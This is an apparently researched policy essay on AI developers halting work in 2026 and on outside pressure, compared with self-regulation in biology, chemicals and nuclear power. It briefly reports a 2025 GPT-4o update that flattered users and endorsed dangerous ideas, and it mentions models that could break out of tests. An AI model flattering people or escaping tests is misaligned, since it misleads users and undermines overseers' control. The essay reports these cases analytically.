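Withholding a model can also make a company's claims harder to check. In April, while Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that experts couldn't validate Anthropic's claims without at least a limited release for independent evaluation. AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* quotes her complaint that the company had given no false-positive rates or comparison with existing automated security tools.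 It also quotes another commentator, Ajder, who thought the claims were substantial and rejected the idea that this was "security theatre". A developer could answer much of Khlaaf's criticism by giving independent testers access while keeping the model from the public.

Other critics accept that the delay is real but consider it much too short. Lifland argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would require many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. On that view, the six-week delay is useful mainly as a precedent.

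Amodei also says Anthropic would stop if it believed it could not build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would discover this or why it would then stop. The halts of 2026 are limited evidence of whether it would, because in each case the company expected to continue developing frontier models.

### What rivals did, and what the halts cost

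Google kept launching models while Anthropic delayed pretraining. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Amodei gives the prospect of such self-improvement as a reason to slow down.

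Anthropic's pretraining delay cannot have caused Google's lead on that index, because the model Anthropic postponed would not have been ready by November. But the launches show that not all of Anthropic's rivals were waiting for it.

A halt uses up a larger share of a lead when the lead is short. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, a six-week delay to all of its progress would use up about half the lead. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, so the same delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. These are upper estimates, since Anthropic continues to improve its existing models while pretraining is on hold.

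The closest thing to a measured loss is Amodei's statement about Mythos, which is an estimate by the company's own chief executive. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Some RL environments were still on hold during part of METR's study, but its estimate is too uncertain to show the effect of a few weeks' partial halt. Neither company has reported losing customers because of a halt, which is unsurprising since the products those customers used stayed on sale.

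OpenAI says its August work came at "great cost" but has not published a figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. A training halt could cost more. Leaving 100,000 GPUs idle for two weeks, at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, would waste about $67 million. OpenAI could have avoided much of such a loss by using the chips for other work.

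The company may lose more computing power to the new safeguards than to the halts, because the safeguards run every day. Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of computing power for running models and monitors all of that activity, which OpenAI estimates adds 20% to the computing power needed. Monitoring then takes one-sixth of the total, the same amount the developer would lose by shutting down those computers for two months of every year.

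## What do employees, customers, investors and courts get companies to do?

Most of the halts in 2026 began with something a company discovered in its own systems or models. Employees, customers and lawsuits have also made companies halt something, but usually only a single contract, a single update or service to a single group of users. There is no well-documented case of any of them stopping a frontier training run.

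### Employees and military contracts

AI developers depend on a small number of skilled people who can easily find work elsewhere. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) attributes staff activism partly to this bargaining power and partly to the expertise and outlook that AI researchers share.

Employees' best-known success concerned Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google won a contract for it in September 2017, and journalists revealed the deal the following March. According to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018), more than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract, and at least a dozen resigned. On 1 June 2018, the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract.

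Google did halt this work, but only after finishing the contract in March 2019. Executives had described the deal as worth $9 million, though The Intercept (2018) reported that Google expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Even $250 million a year would have been about 0.2% of the 2017 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Reports differ on whether Google promised anything beyond Maven. A staff email quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018) claimed that Google would not pursue similar contracts, while The Intercept's sources said it had not ruled out other military AI work. Later that month, Google published a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons* reports that Google dropped it in February 2025, citing a need to support the national security of democracies.

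In 2026, Google agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". When news of the deal leaked, close to 600 employees signed a letter against it. The total later reached about 1,000, but Google kept the deal. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports several reasons why staff had less influence than in 2018. Layoffs had weakened their bargaining position, and Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists and the social network they had used to organise. Google could also point out that rivals had accepted the same terms.

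Staff at Google and OpenAI used a joint letter to try to deal with the problem of rivals. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes its warning that officials were trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in". The signatories hoped that each company would hold out if it knew the other would too, as in an assurance game. Both companies signed deals with the Pentagon anyway.

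OpenAI's deal provoked a stronger reaction. Employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. The pressure led to a promise of tighter terms, which is closer to a safety measure than to a halt. It is hard to tell whether staff or customers had more influence, because they protested at the same time.

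### What a resignation can do

A researcher who resigns can no longer argue from inside the company but can speak more freely in public. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that confidentiality agreements took away much of that freedom. The Hill reports that they asked companies to stop using agreements that ban criticism about risks.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a post on X accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that the post drew more than 115 million views. He left after four months, two months before he would have received any shares, so he had less financial reason to praise or protect the company than many people who resign. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

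Coxon said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but he worried about where competition would lead the industry. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

Coxon's resignation drew attention to the danger, but there is no good evidence that it led to a halt or a safety measure. Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published his September essay and promised to admit embedded evaluators. The timing suggests a connection, but Amodei gave other reasons for changing his mind, and such a long essay and large promise probably took more than four days to prepare.

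### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the signatory list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. By the next day the letter had 1,224 signatories, including Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

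The letter warns that AI may soon automate AI research and speed up progress beyond people's ability to control the results. It asks the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". It doesn't ask any company to halt work or adopt a safety measure. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

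This restraint helped the letter attract senior signatories. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people could sign if they thought the world should prepare to slow down, even if they thought it was too early to slow down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of human extinction from AI, considered the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but objected that it played down the danger. For instance, the phrase "address emerging risks" could refer to models that break out of tests or to models that replace humanity.

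Mowshowitz also reproduces a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind had signed. These percentages understate support among researchers, because organisers seem to have concentrated on senior technical staff. Almost nobody from xAI appears to have signed.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, as Axios reports. In the Maven letter, by contrast, staff demanded something their employer did not want to give. A company can endorse "Pacing the Frontier" without changing anything it does. OpenAI had begun stopping risky tool use before the letter appeared, so the letter did not cause that halt. Its more important effect may be that each company now knows that senior people at its rivals share some of its fears.

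### Can recruits spread a safety practice?

Companies also compete for recruits. Amodei says rivals take more interest in a responsible practice once recruits cite it, and he asks people who join Anthropic because of such a practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He sees similar effects among customers and in the media, and calls the process a "Race to the Top".

Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that some recruits may not mean what they say. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise X, so a rival could overestimate how much X matters to the people it wants to hire. He still thinks the effects are usually good. A rival may adopt a useful practice even if it overestimates how much candidates care, but it may drop the practice if it discovers the mistake. It may also choose a practice that impresses candidates over a less visible one that reduces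 more risk.

In his essay, Amodei doesn't name a practice that spread in this way or say how many recruits it took. At an earlier Council on Foreign Relations event, he gave two examples of Anthropic's influence. One was its Responsible Scaling Policy, and rivals soon published similar policies. The other was a halt, in which Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, partly because it did not want to start a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, which started a race anyway.

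Rivals matched the policy but not the delay, as the race models would predict, though two examples are weak evidence. Recruiting is a particularly poor way to spread halts from one company to another, because people who think frontier development should stop are unlikely to apply for jobs in it.

Mowshowitz's broader objection is that Anthropic has to stay near the front to lead by example, which speeds up the race it wants to make safer. Amodei acknowledges this tension. He says a company that is not in the lead can still lead by example, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz concludes from this that Anthropic does not need to race so hard.

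### Public campaigns

The largest early campaign for a halt was an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published on 22 March 2023. It called on all developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio.

No leading developer announced a pause in response to the letter. In April, Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was correcting a claim in an early version of the letter, not agreeing to a pause. In May, Google said it was training Gemini, its next generation of models. In July, Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI.

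Safety measures did spread during those six months. The first White House commitments came in July, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy followed in September. The letter may have contributed by drawing politicians' attention to AI, but the success of ChatGPT and the release of GPT-4 were drawing attention to it anyway.

In 2025, the institute made a broader demand, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific consensus that it would be safe and strong public support for building it. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories. The institute's own polling found that 64% of respondents agreed with its position and 5% supported the status quo. Developers carried on, and people who agreed in the poll had not necessarily stopped using ChatGPT or changed how they voted.

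Protesters have also targeted individual companies. Tech Trenches mentions a demonstration of more than a hundred people outside Anthropic in San Francisco, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety that declared Anthropic was not a safe lab. Anthropic delayed pretraining that autumn, but its account does not connect the delay to the protesters.

Public pressure worked better against facial recognition. In June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies acted within a week of each other. IBM left the general-purpose facial recognition business. Amazon banned police from using its Rekognition software for a year, and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until a federal law governed it.

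Researchers had shown two years earlier that some commercial systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The companies knew about the problem well before they stopped, so the protests are the most likely reason for the timing. The halts also cost the companies little. Microsoft said it was not selling facial recognition to US police at the time, and police use was probably a tiny part of Amazon's business.

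### Customers

Customers can respond to a bad product within hours, and the company can see their response. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had at the time. Users soon posted examples of the model flattering them and endorsing foolish or dangerous ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The update had passed OpenAI's usual tests, and users in a small trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later concluded that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. It promised to test for flattery and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

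In this case, complaints led OpenAI both to halt and to adopt safety measures. It could stop quickly because the previous version was ready to replace the faulty one, so customers lost nothing they wanted to keep.

Customers reacted very differently that August, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Many had grown attached to the old model, including its flattery, and after they complained, OpenAI restored it within days for paying subscribers. Customers may therefore push a company to keep a model that a safety team would rather withdraw.

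Large customers can also push for weaker limits. When Anthropic refused the "all lawful purposes" terms, the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Legal experts told Nolan that Google's contract requires it to adjust its safeguards if they block something lawful that the government wants to do.

### Lawsuits against Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play invented or famous characters. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots. Other families sued later. By the end of 2024, the company had introduced a separate, more restrictive model for users under 18, and it added parental tools in 2025.

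In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the Florida case to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US constitution. That October, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, first limiting their chats to two hours a day. They could still use other features, such as making videos.

The company made the change without a court order. The lawsuits made future harm more expensive, but regulators were also asking questions, and members of Congress had just proposed banning such chatbots for minors. The company adopted safety measures first. About a year later it halted the service for minors, who by its own account made up less than a tenth of its users, and kept it available to adults.

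### Why liability reaches catastrophes poorly

Lawsuits of this kind need a victim, a harm that has already happened, a plausible chain of causes leading back to the company, and a company that can pay. Anthropic's stock-market listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion. If a company of that size has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, its expected liability is $1 billion, the same as the expected harm. If the possible harm is $10 trillion, the expected harm is $100 billion. But the company cannot lose more than its entire value, so its expected liability is at most $15 billion, or 15% of the expected harm.

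Whether liability gives a company a reason to halt also depends on the legal standard. Amodei wants companies to be liable when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", which is broadly how negligence law already works. Under that rule, a company that took the precautions a court considers reasonable may owe nothing for an accident that happens anyway. In the worked example with two firms and a prize of 100, a firm would halt if each accident cost it more than 300. But if a court considered its safeguards sufficient, the firm would owe no damages for its remaining 10% chance of an accident, so halting would save it nothing in damages, however high they were set. A rule that makes companies pay regardless of how careful they were gives them more reason to halt.

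Insurance can make a company pay every year for the risk of a distant loss. An insurer can charge careless companies more, inspect them, and require safeguards before it agrees to cover them. But a policy pays only up to a limit. If the limit is $1 billion and the chance of a disaster is 1%, the expected payout is $10 million, whether the disaster would cost $1 billion or $10 trillion. The premium therefore gives the company no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster.

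Insurers also rely on past claims to set prices, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. A flaw in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once, whereas house fires mostly happen separately. An insurer could respond by excluding AI from its policies. This might stop a release if customers or the law required insurance, but otherwise the developer can release the model uninsured.

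Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep existing liability but think it is insufficient. Liability works best on harms that are serious enough to sue over but small enough for a company to pay for, like those alleged against Character.AI.

### Investors

Investors can influence a developer by supplying or withholding money, electing directors and trading its shares. They have reason to want some safety measures, because a serious accident could destroy the value of their investment. But a developer's value also depends on selling new models. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* describes companies as caught between safety and investors' demands for quick releases. Zoller's *Anthropic-Aktie im Fokus* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $23.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a loss large enough to give it reason to care what investors think.

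The disclosure in Anthropic's prospectus made its pretraining delay more credible, but there is no sign that investors had asked for the delay. Other companies could still learn from investors' reaction whether a halt is expensive. On 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45, according to WPXI. At the share count implied by its listing, that added roughly $260 billion to the company's value. The rise does not by itself show that investors reward caution.

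But MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track those indexes would have to buy its shares. *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices* (Lu Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that index funds, including those tracking other indexes, could buy more than $19 billion of Anthropic's shares in the first month. Only about 6% of the company's shares were available to trade (Asianet Newsable, *ANT Stock’s $1.5T Debut Won’t Immediately Move The Needle*), so heavy buying could raise the price a lot.

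The shares were also rising before the announcement. Zoller's figures imply a price of about $82.80 before trading on Friday 27 November, and WPXI's imply a close of $91.88 that day, a rise of 11%. On Monday the shares were up about 7% in the morning, according to Tech Trenches, and more than twice that by the close. The increase during Monday could reflect buying by index funds, which tend to trade near the close, or investors slowly warming to the essay.

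The index explanation also has weaknesses. MSCI had announced the addition about ten days earlier, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* reports, so traders had time to buy in advance. Shares can also fall when a company joins an index, as SpaceX's did by nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride*. Comparing the price with those of other AI shares in the minutes after the essay appeared would give better evidence. The price alone suggests only that investors did not see a six-week delay as a disaster, perhaps because they had already read about it in the prospectus.

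### When is pressure likely to produce a halt?

The table compares the cases in which people outside management wanted a company to stop or change something specific.

| Case | What people objected to | Visible harm | What a halt would cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | One contract | Feared | At most about 0.2% of Alphabet's revenue | Halt when the contract ended |
| Facial recognition, 2020 | Sales to police | Errors that researchers had measured | Probably very little | Halt |
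| GPT-4o update, 2025 | One update | Examples within days | Almost nothing | Halt and safety measures |
| Character.AI, 2024–25 | Chatbots for minors | Deaths alleged in lawsuits | Less than a tenth of users | Safety measures, then a halt |
| Open letter, 2023 | All training beyond GPT-4 | Mostly in the future | Each developer's next generation of models | No halt |
| OpenAI and the Pentagon, 2026 | Military use of general models | Feared | A contract and government goodwill | A promise to revise terms |
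| Google and the Pentagon, 2026 | Military use of general models | Feared | A contract and government goodwill | Neither |

A halt seems more likely when the product is narrow, the harm is visible and little revenue is at stake. Of these three factors, revenue fits the results best. Maven led to a halt even though employees were objecting to harm they feared, not harm they had seen, and in all four halts the company could stop without giving up its main business.

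Clearview AI, which sells police a search engine for faces, helps distinguish between these explanations. Its product is narrow, and its critics had much the same evidence about facial recognition as Amazon's critics. But police were its main customers, and it kept selling to them after the larger companies stopped. A lawsuit achieved more than the protests had. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies in the United States, and to stop selling to police in Illinois for five years.

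These cases can suggest a pattern but can't establish one. They are famous, and journalists pay more attention when a company gives in than when it ignores a complaint. Narrow products also tend to bring in less money, so with so few cases it is hard to tell whether companies gave in because the product was narrow or because it earned little. A fairer test would be to list every petition, boycott and lawsuit against AI companies in a given year, record how broad each product was and how much it earned, and only then look up which companies stopped.

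## What does self-regulation in other fields show?

Biologists have halted dangerous experiments by agreement among themselves, and the American chemical and nuclear industries have each set up programmes to make their members safer. The biologists' halts lasted for months, and the researchers had little money at stake. The nuclear programme has a better record than the chemical one, and it had the backing of inspectors and a strong regulator.

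### The gene-splicing moratorium

In 1971, Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes cancer in hamsters. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course Mertz attended, feared the bacteria could spread cancer and urged Berg to stop the work. Mertz gave up the experiment. *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022) recounts that Pollack and a colleague also drafted a public warning but never sent it.

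Berg's group lost its lead because it held back. In 1973, another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who ran other laboratories, to copy frog genes in bacteria, an experiment that seemed much less dangerous. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), their success took priority in gene cloning from Berg's group and upset Berg. The race models predict roughly this result for a unilateral halt, although the group that got ahead did so with a safer experiment.

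The next halt came on 26 July 1974, when a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Berg published a letter asking all scientists to put off two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria antibiotic resistance they did not already have, and the other was joining genes from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The letter urged only caution with other animal genes, so much of the field could carry on.

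Many scientists objected to the moratorium, but *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports that it was "universally observed", and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* supports this. Nobody inspected laboratories to check, and Berg was the moratorium's chief organiser. But scientists had little to gain from breaking it in secret, because scientific credit comes from publishing. An AI developer, however, could later profit from a model it trained in secret during a halt.

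The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume most of the work under containment rules that were stricter for experiments judged riskier. They kept a few experiments off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology, issued similar guidelines in July 1976. Berg says scientists accepted inconvenient rules partly because they did not want other people to write the rules for them.

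He also reports that researchers have since done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health. The moratorium therefore shows that scientists can stop work when they agree to, but it probably does not show that stopping prevented a disaster.

### What happened when money arrived

Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium. The named inventors, Cohen and Boyer, had both signed Berg's letter. The application did not violate the moratorium, which covered only experiments, but it gave the university and its scientists a stake in the work going ahead. Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in April 1976. The NIH guidelines that followed did not bind privately funded research.

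Several groups were soon racing to clone the insulin gene. At the University of California, San Francisco, a researcher began copying rat insulin genes in January 1977 using a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi describes this as a mistake. But the laboratory learned of the breach on 4 February and kept working with the copied genes into March before eventually destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory around that time wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

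The rules restricted work with natural genes from higher organisms, so Genentech paid chemists to build an insulin gene artificially, which was legal, and won the insulin race in 1978. The rules led Genentech to use a method that avoided the hazard they were meant to contain, but they did little to slow the race.

Berg doubts that another Asilomar would succeed in fields such as stem cells and genetically modified crops, where economic interests and ethical disagreements are strong. Economic interests and ethical disagreements are also strong in AI.

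### Pauses in research on dangerous viruses

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Critics feared that the virus might escape, or that someone might copy it from the published method. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on work to make H5N1 more transmissible.

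They extended the pause, which lasted about a year with no publicly known breach. In January 2013, the researchers declared it over in countries that had settled the conditions for such work. Researchers who relied on US funding had to wait for the US government's policy, which came the following month.

The US government began its own, broader pause in October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The NIH later exempted some projects. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government adopted a system for reviewing such experiments before funding them.

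Researchers lost time and publications during both pauses, but few of them were giving up sales. Governments paid for most of the work, so they could stop a project by withholding a grant. They do not have the same leverage over frontier AI developers, which raise most of their money from customers and investors.

A later halt in biology failed because of one scientist. In 2015, researchers called for a halt to using gene editing to create babies with inheritable changes, in a process that *Trust in Science* compares to the one before Asilomar. Most of the field held back, but in 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen with modest resources, announced that he had created such babies. Frontier AI training is too expensive for a lone scientist, but further training a model with public weights may not be.

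### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. US polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, and the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. In 1989, the industry's main American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join.

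Its six codes contained more than 100 practices, such as working continually to reduce waste, but did not specify how much waste a company had to cut. Companies set their own targets and graded their own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so for failing to meet the codes.

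King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size making similar products.

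Members were dirtier than non-members in the same line of business. They also improved more slowly after joining. When King and Lenox compared companies with their own earlier records, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant, but this comparison relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, and more confident that it did not make members improve faster.

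The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Anyone who looked only at members' emissions would have seen them fall and might have credited Responsible Care. Readers could make the same mistake with the scores for the White House AI commitments, which cover only signatories.

King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a kind of insurance. A dirty company in the programme looked much like a clean one, and after an accident it could cite its membership as evidence of good practice.

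Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using statistical methods designed to account for which kinds of company choose to join. They found that membership made plants pollute more than comparable non-members, and that the increase was larger than a typical plant's yearly cut in pollution. But a companion study by the same economists found that members had fewer industrial accidents. The two results are compatible because an explosion damages the company's own plant and workers, whereas pollution mostly harms other people, so a company has more reason to follow the accident rules even without enforcement.

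### Nuclear operators and their inspectors

In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear operators responded that year by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, INPO has 27 members, who support it because they recognize that any one operator's actions affect all of them.

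INPO sends teams of its own staff and experts on loan from other operators to each plant. They watch how people work and grade the plant, and the grade affects what its owner pays for insurance. According to slides published by CSIS, a think tank in Washington, INPO takes persistent problems to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to changes of leadership or the shutdown of a plant. The reports are confidential, which encourages staff to be frank but prevents the public from checking them.

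INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can close a reactor. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice given the agency its assessment of a plant. The agency then carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, judges INPO's self-regulation a surprising success. Better safety also saved operators money. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* cites a 1998 MIT modelling study that found INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns. Recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

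The evidence for INPO is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care. Every American operator belongs to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members, and government regulation became stricter after Three Mile Island too. Some of the praise comes from insiders such as James Ellis, a former head of INPO, who lists independence and attention from chief executives among the reasons it works. INPO's inspections also did not prevent a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002, when workers found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel.

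### Conditions that recur

| | DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | H5N1 pause, 2012–13 | Responsible Care to 1996 | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | A young research field | 39 signatories and their laboratories | 130 to 160 companies | 27 members |
| Shared blame | Fear of laws covering everyone | Public alarm about the whole field | Strong after Bhopal | Strong after Three Mile Island |
| Inspection | None | None specific to the pause | Companies graded themselves | Visits by staff and peers |
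| Sanctions | Colleagues' disapproval | Colleagues' disapproval | Expulsion, never used | Higher insurance costs, pressure on boards |
| Government behind it | Funded much of the work | Funded most of the work | Regulated pollution but did not enforce the codes | Could close a reactor |
| Money at stake | Little at first | Little | The cost of cutting pollution | A great deal, but little of it could go to rivals |
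| Result | Held for seven months | Held for about a year | Members improved no faster | Probably safer plants |

Shared blame appears in every column, including Responsible Care's, so it may persuade companies to start a programme but not be enough to make it work. The two halts held without inspections or formal penalties, but they were short and covered work that brought in little money.

One could object that people choose analogies to suit their conclusions. Someone who believes in voluntary restraint will cite Asilomar, and someone who does not will cite Responsible Care. But each side's evidence also includes a case that counts against its view. During the insulin race, scientists from the field that had invented the moratorium broke the rules that succeeded it within two years of Asilomar. INPO, however, exposed one of its own members to a shutdown, even though an idle reactor is expensive.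 Self-regulation can therefore lead to costly halts, at least when a government agency gives the order.

### How AI developers compare

The small number of frontier developers is an advantage. Six companies signed the White House accord, far fewer than belong to INPO. David Victor, who sits on INPO's advisory board, argues in the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) that a few firms could control most of the frontier market, and that a group should start with the big ones in the United States. But a new AI developer can start work without asking the existing ones, whereas a nuclear plant needs a licence to open. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the Paris call, a declaration promising to shut down their systems when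 things go wrong. Companies can also stay out, as Google and Meta did, and it is unclear who would enforce the promise.

Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, thinks that an accident at one AI company would hurt the others, as was the case for nuclear operators after Three Mile Island. That would probably be true of a catastrophe, but the incidents of 2026 were much smaller. A customer who loses confidence in ChatGPT can switch to Claude or Gemini, so a company may even gain business from a rival's accident. Victor thinks that probably none of the AI incidents so far is serious enough to inspire a strong system of self-regulation.

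Shared blame can also lead companies to choose the wrong remedy. King and Lenox point out that the chemical industry wanted to protect its reputation, which a trade association can do by changing what people think without reducing pollution. AI developers could likewise adopt audits that reassure the public more than they reduce the danger.

AI self-regulation mostly lacks sanctions, and the Frontier Model Forum resembles the early Responsible Care more than INPO. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a stronger body. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that they first wanted federal oversight and then turned to a body of their own, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* traces the idea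 to Demis Hassabis, who proposed that such a body test the most powerful models before release.

FINRA's power comes from the law. Most brokers who deal with the public have to belong to it, so expulsion can end a broker's business, and a federal agency supervises FINRA's work. An AI authority that companies could leave at any time would have much less power over them. If it gained the power to keep models off the market, smaller companies would have reason to worry about who controlled it. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, has already accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

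Inspection is developing faster. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes a White House statement that the accord's signatories will have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December. INPO's practice of borrowing experts from other members would be hard to copy, because AI companies do not want rivals' engineers studying their methods. Victor suggests recruiting from the many top engineers who worry about keeping AI under control. METR's researchers at Anthropic already do part of this job, though Victor thinks embedded evaluators are not independent enough.

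Inspectors also need to know what good practice looks like. Reactors change slowly, and INPO can compare a plant with dozens of similar ones over many years. According to the CSIS slides, some members still challenged INPO during its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more authority. If an AI body founded in 2027 took as long, it would gain that authority in about 2032, after several more generations of models.

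Victor considers the lack of a credible government threat to be AI's biggest problem today. This may be an overstatement, since the US government ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026. But the nuclear regulator has permanent inspectors, licences it can withdraw and decades of practice, so a nuclear operator knows roughly what will happen if it ignores INPO. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered an institute like INPO for offshore drilling. Claims Journal (2010) reports that the commission's co-chairman wanted such an institute only in addition to strong federal regulation.

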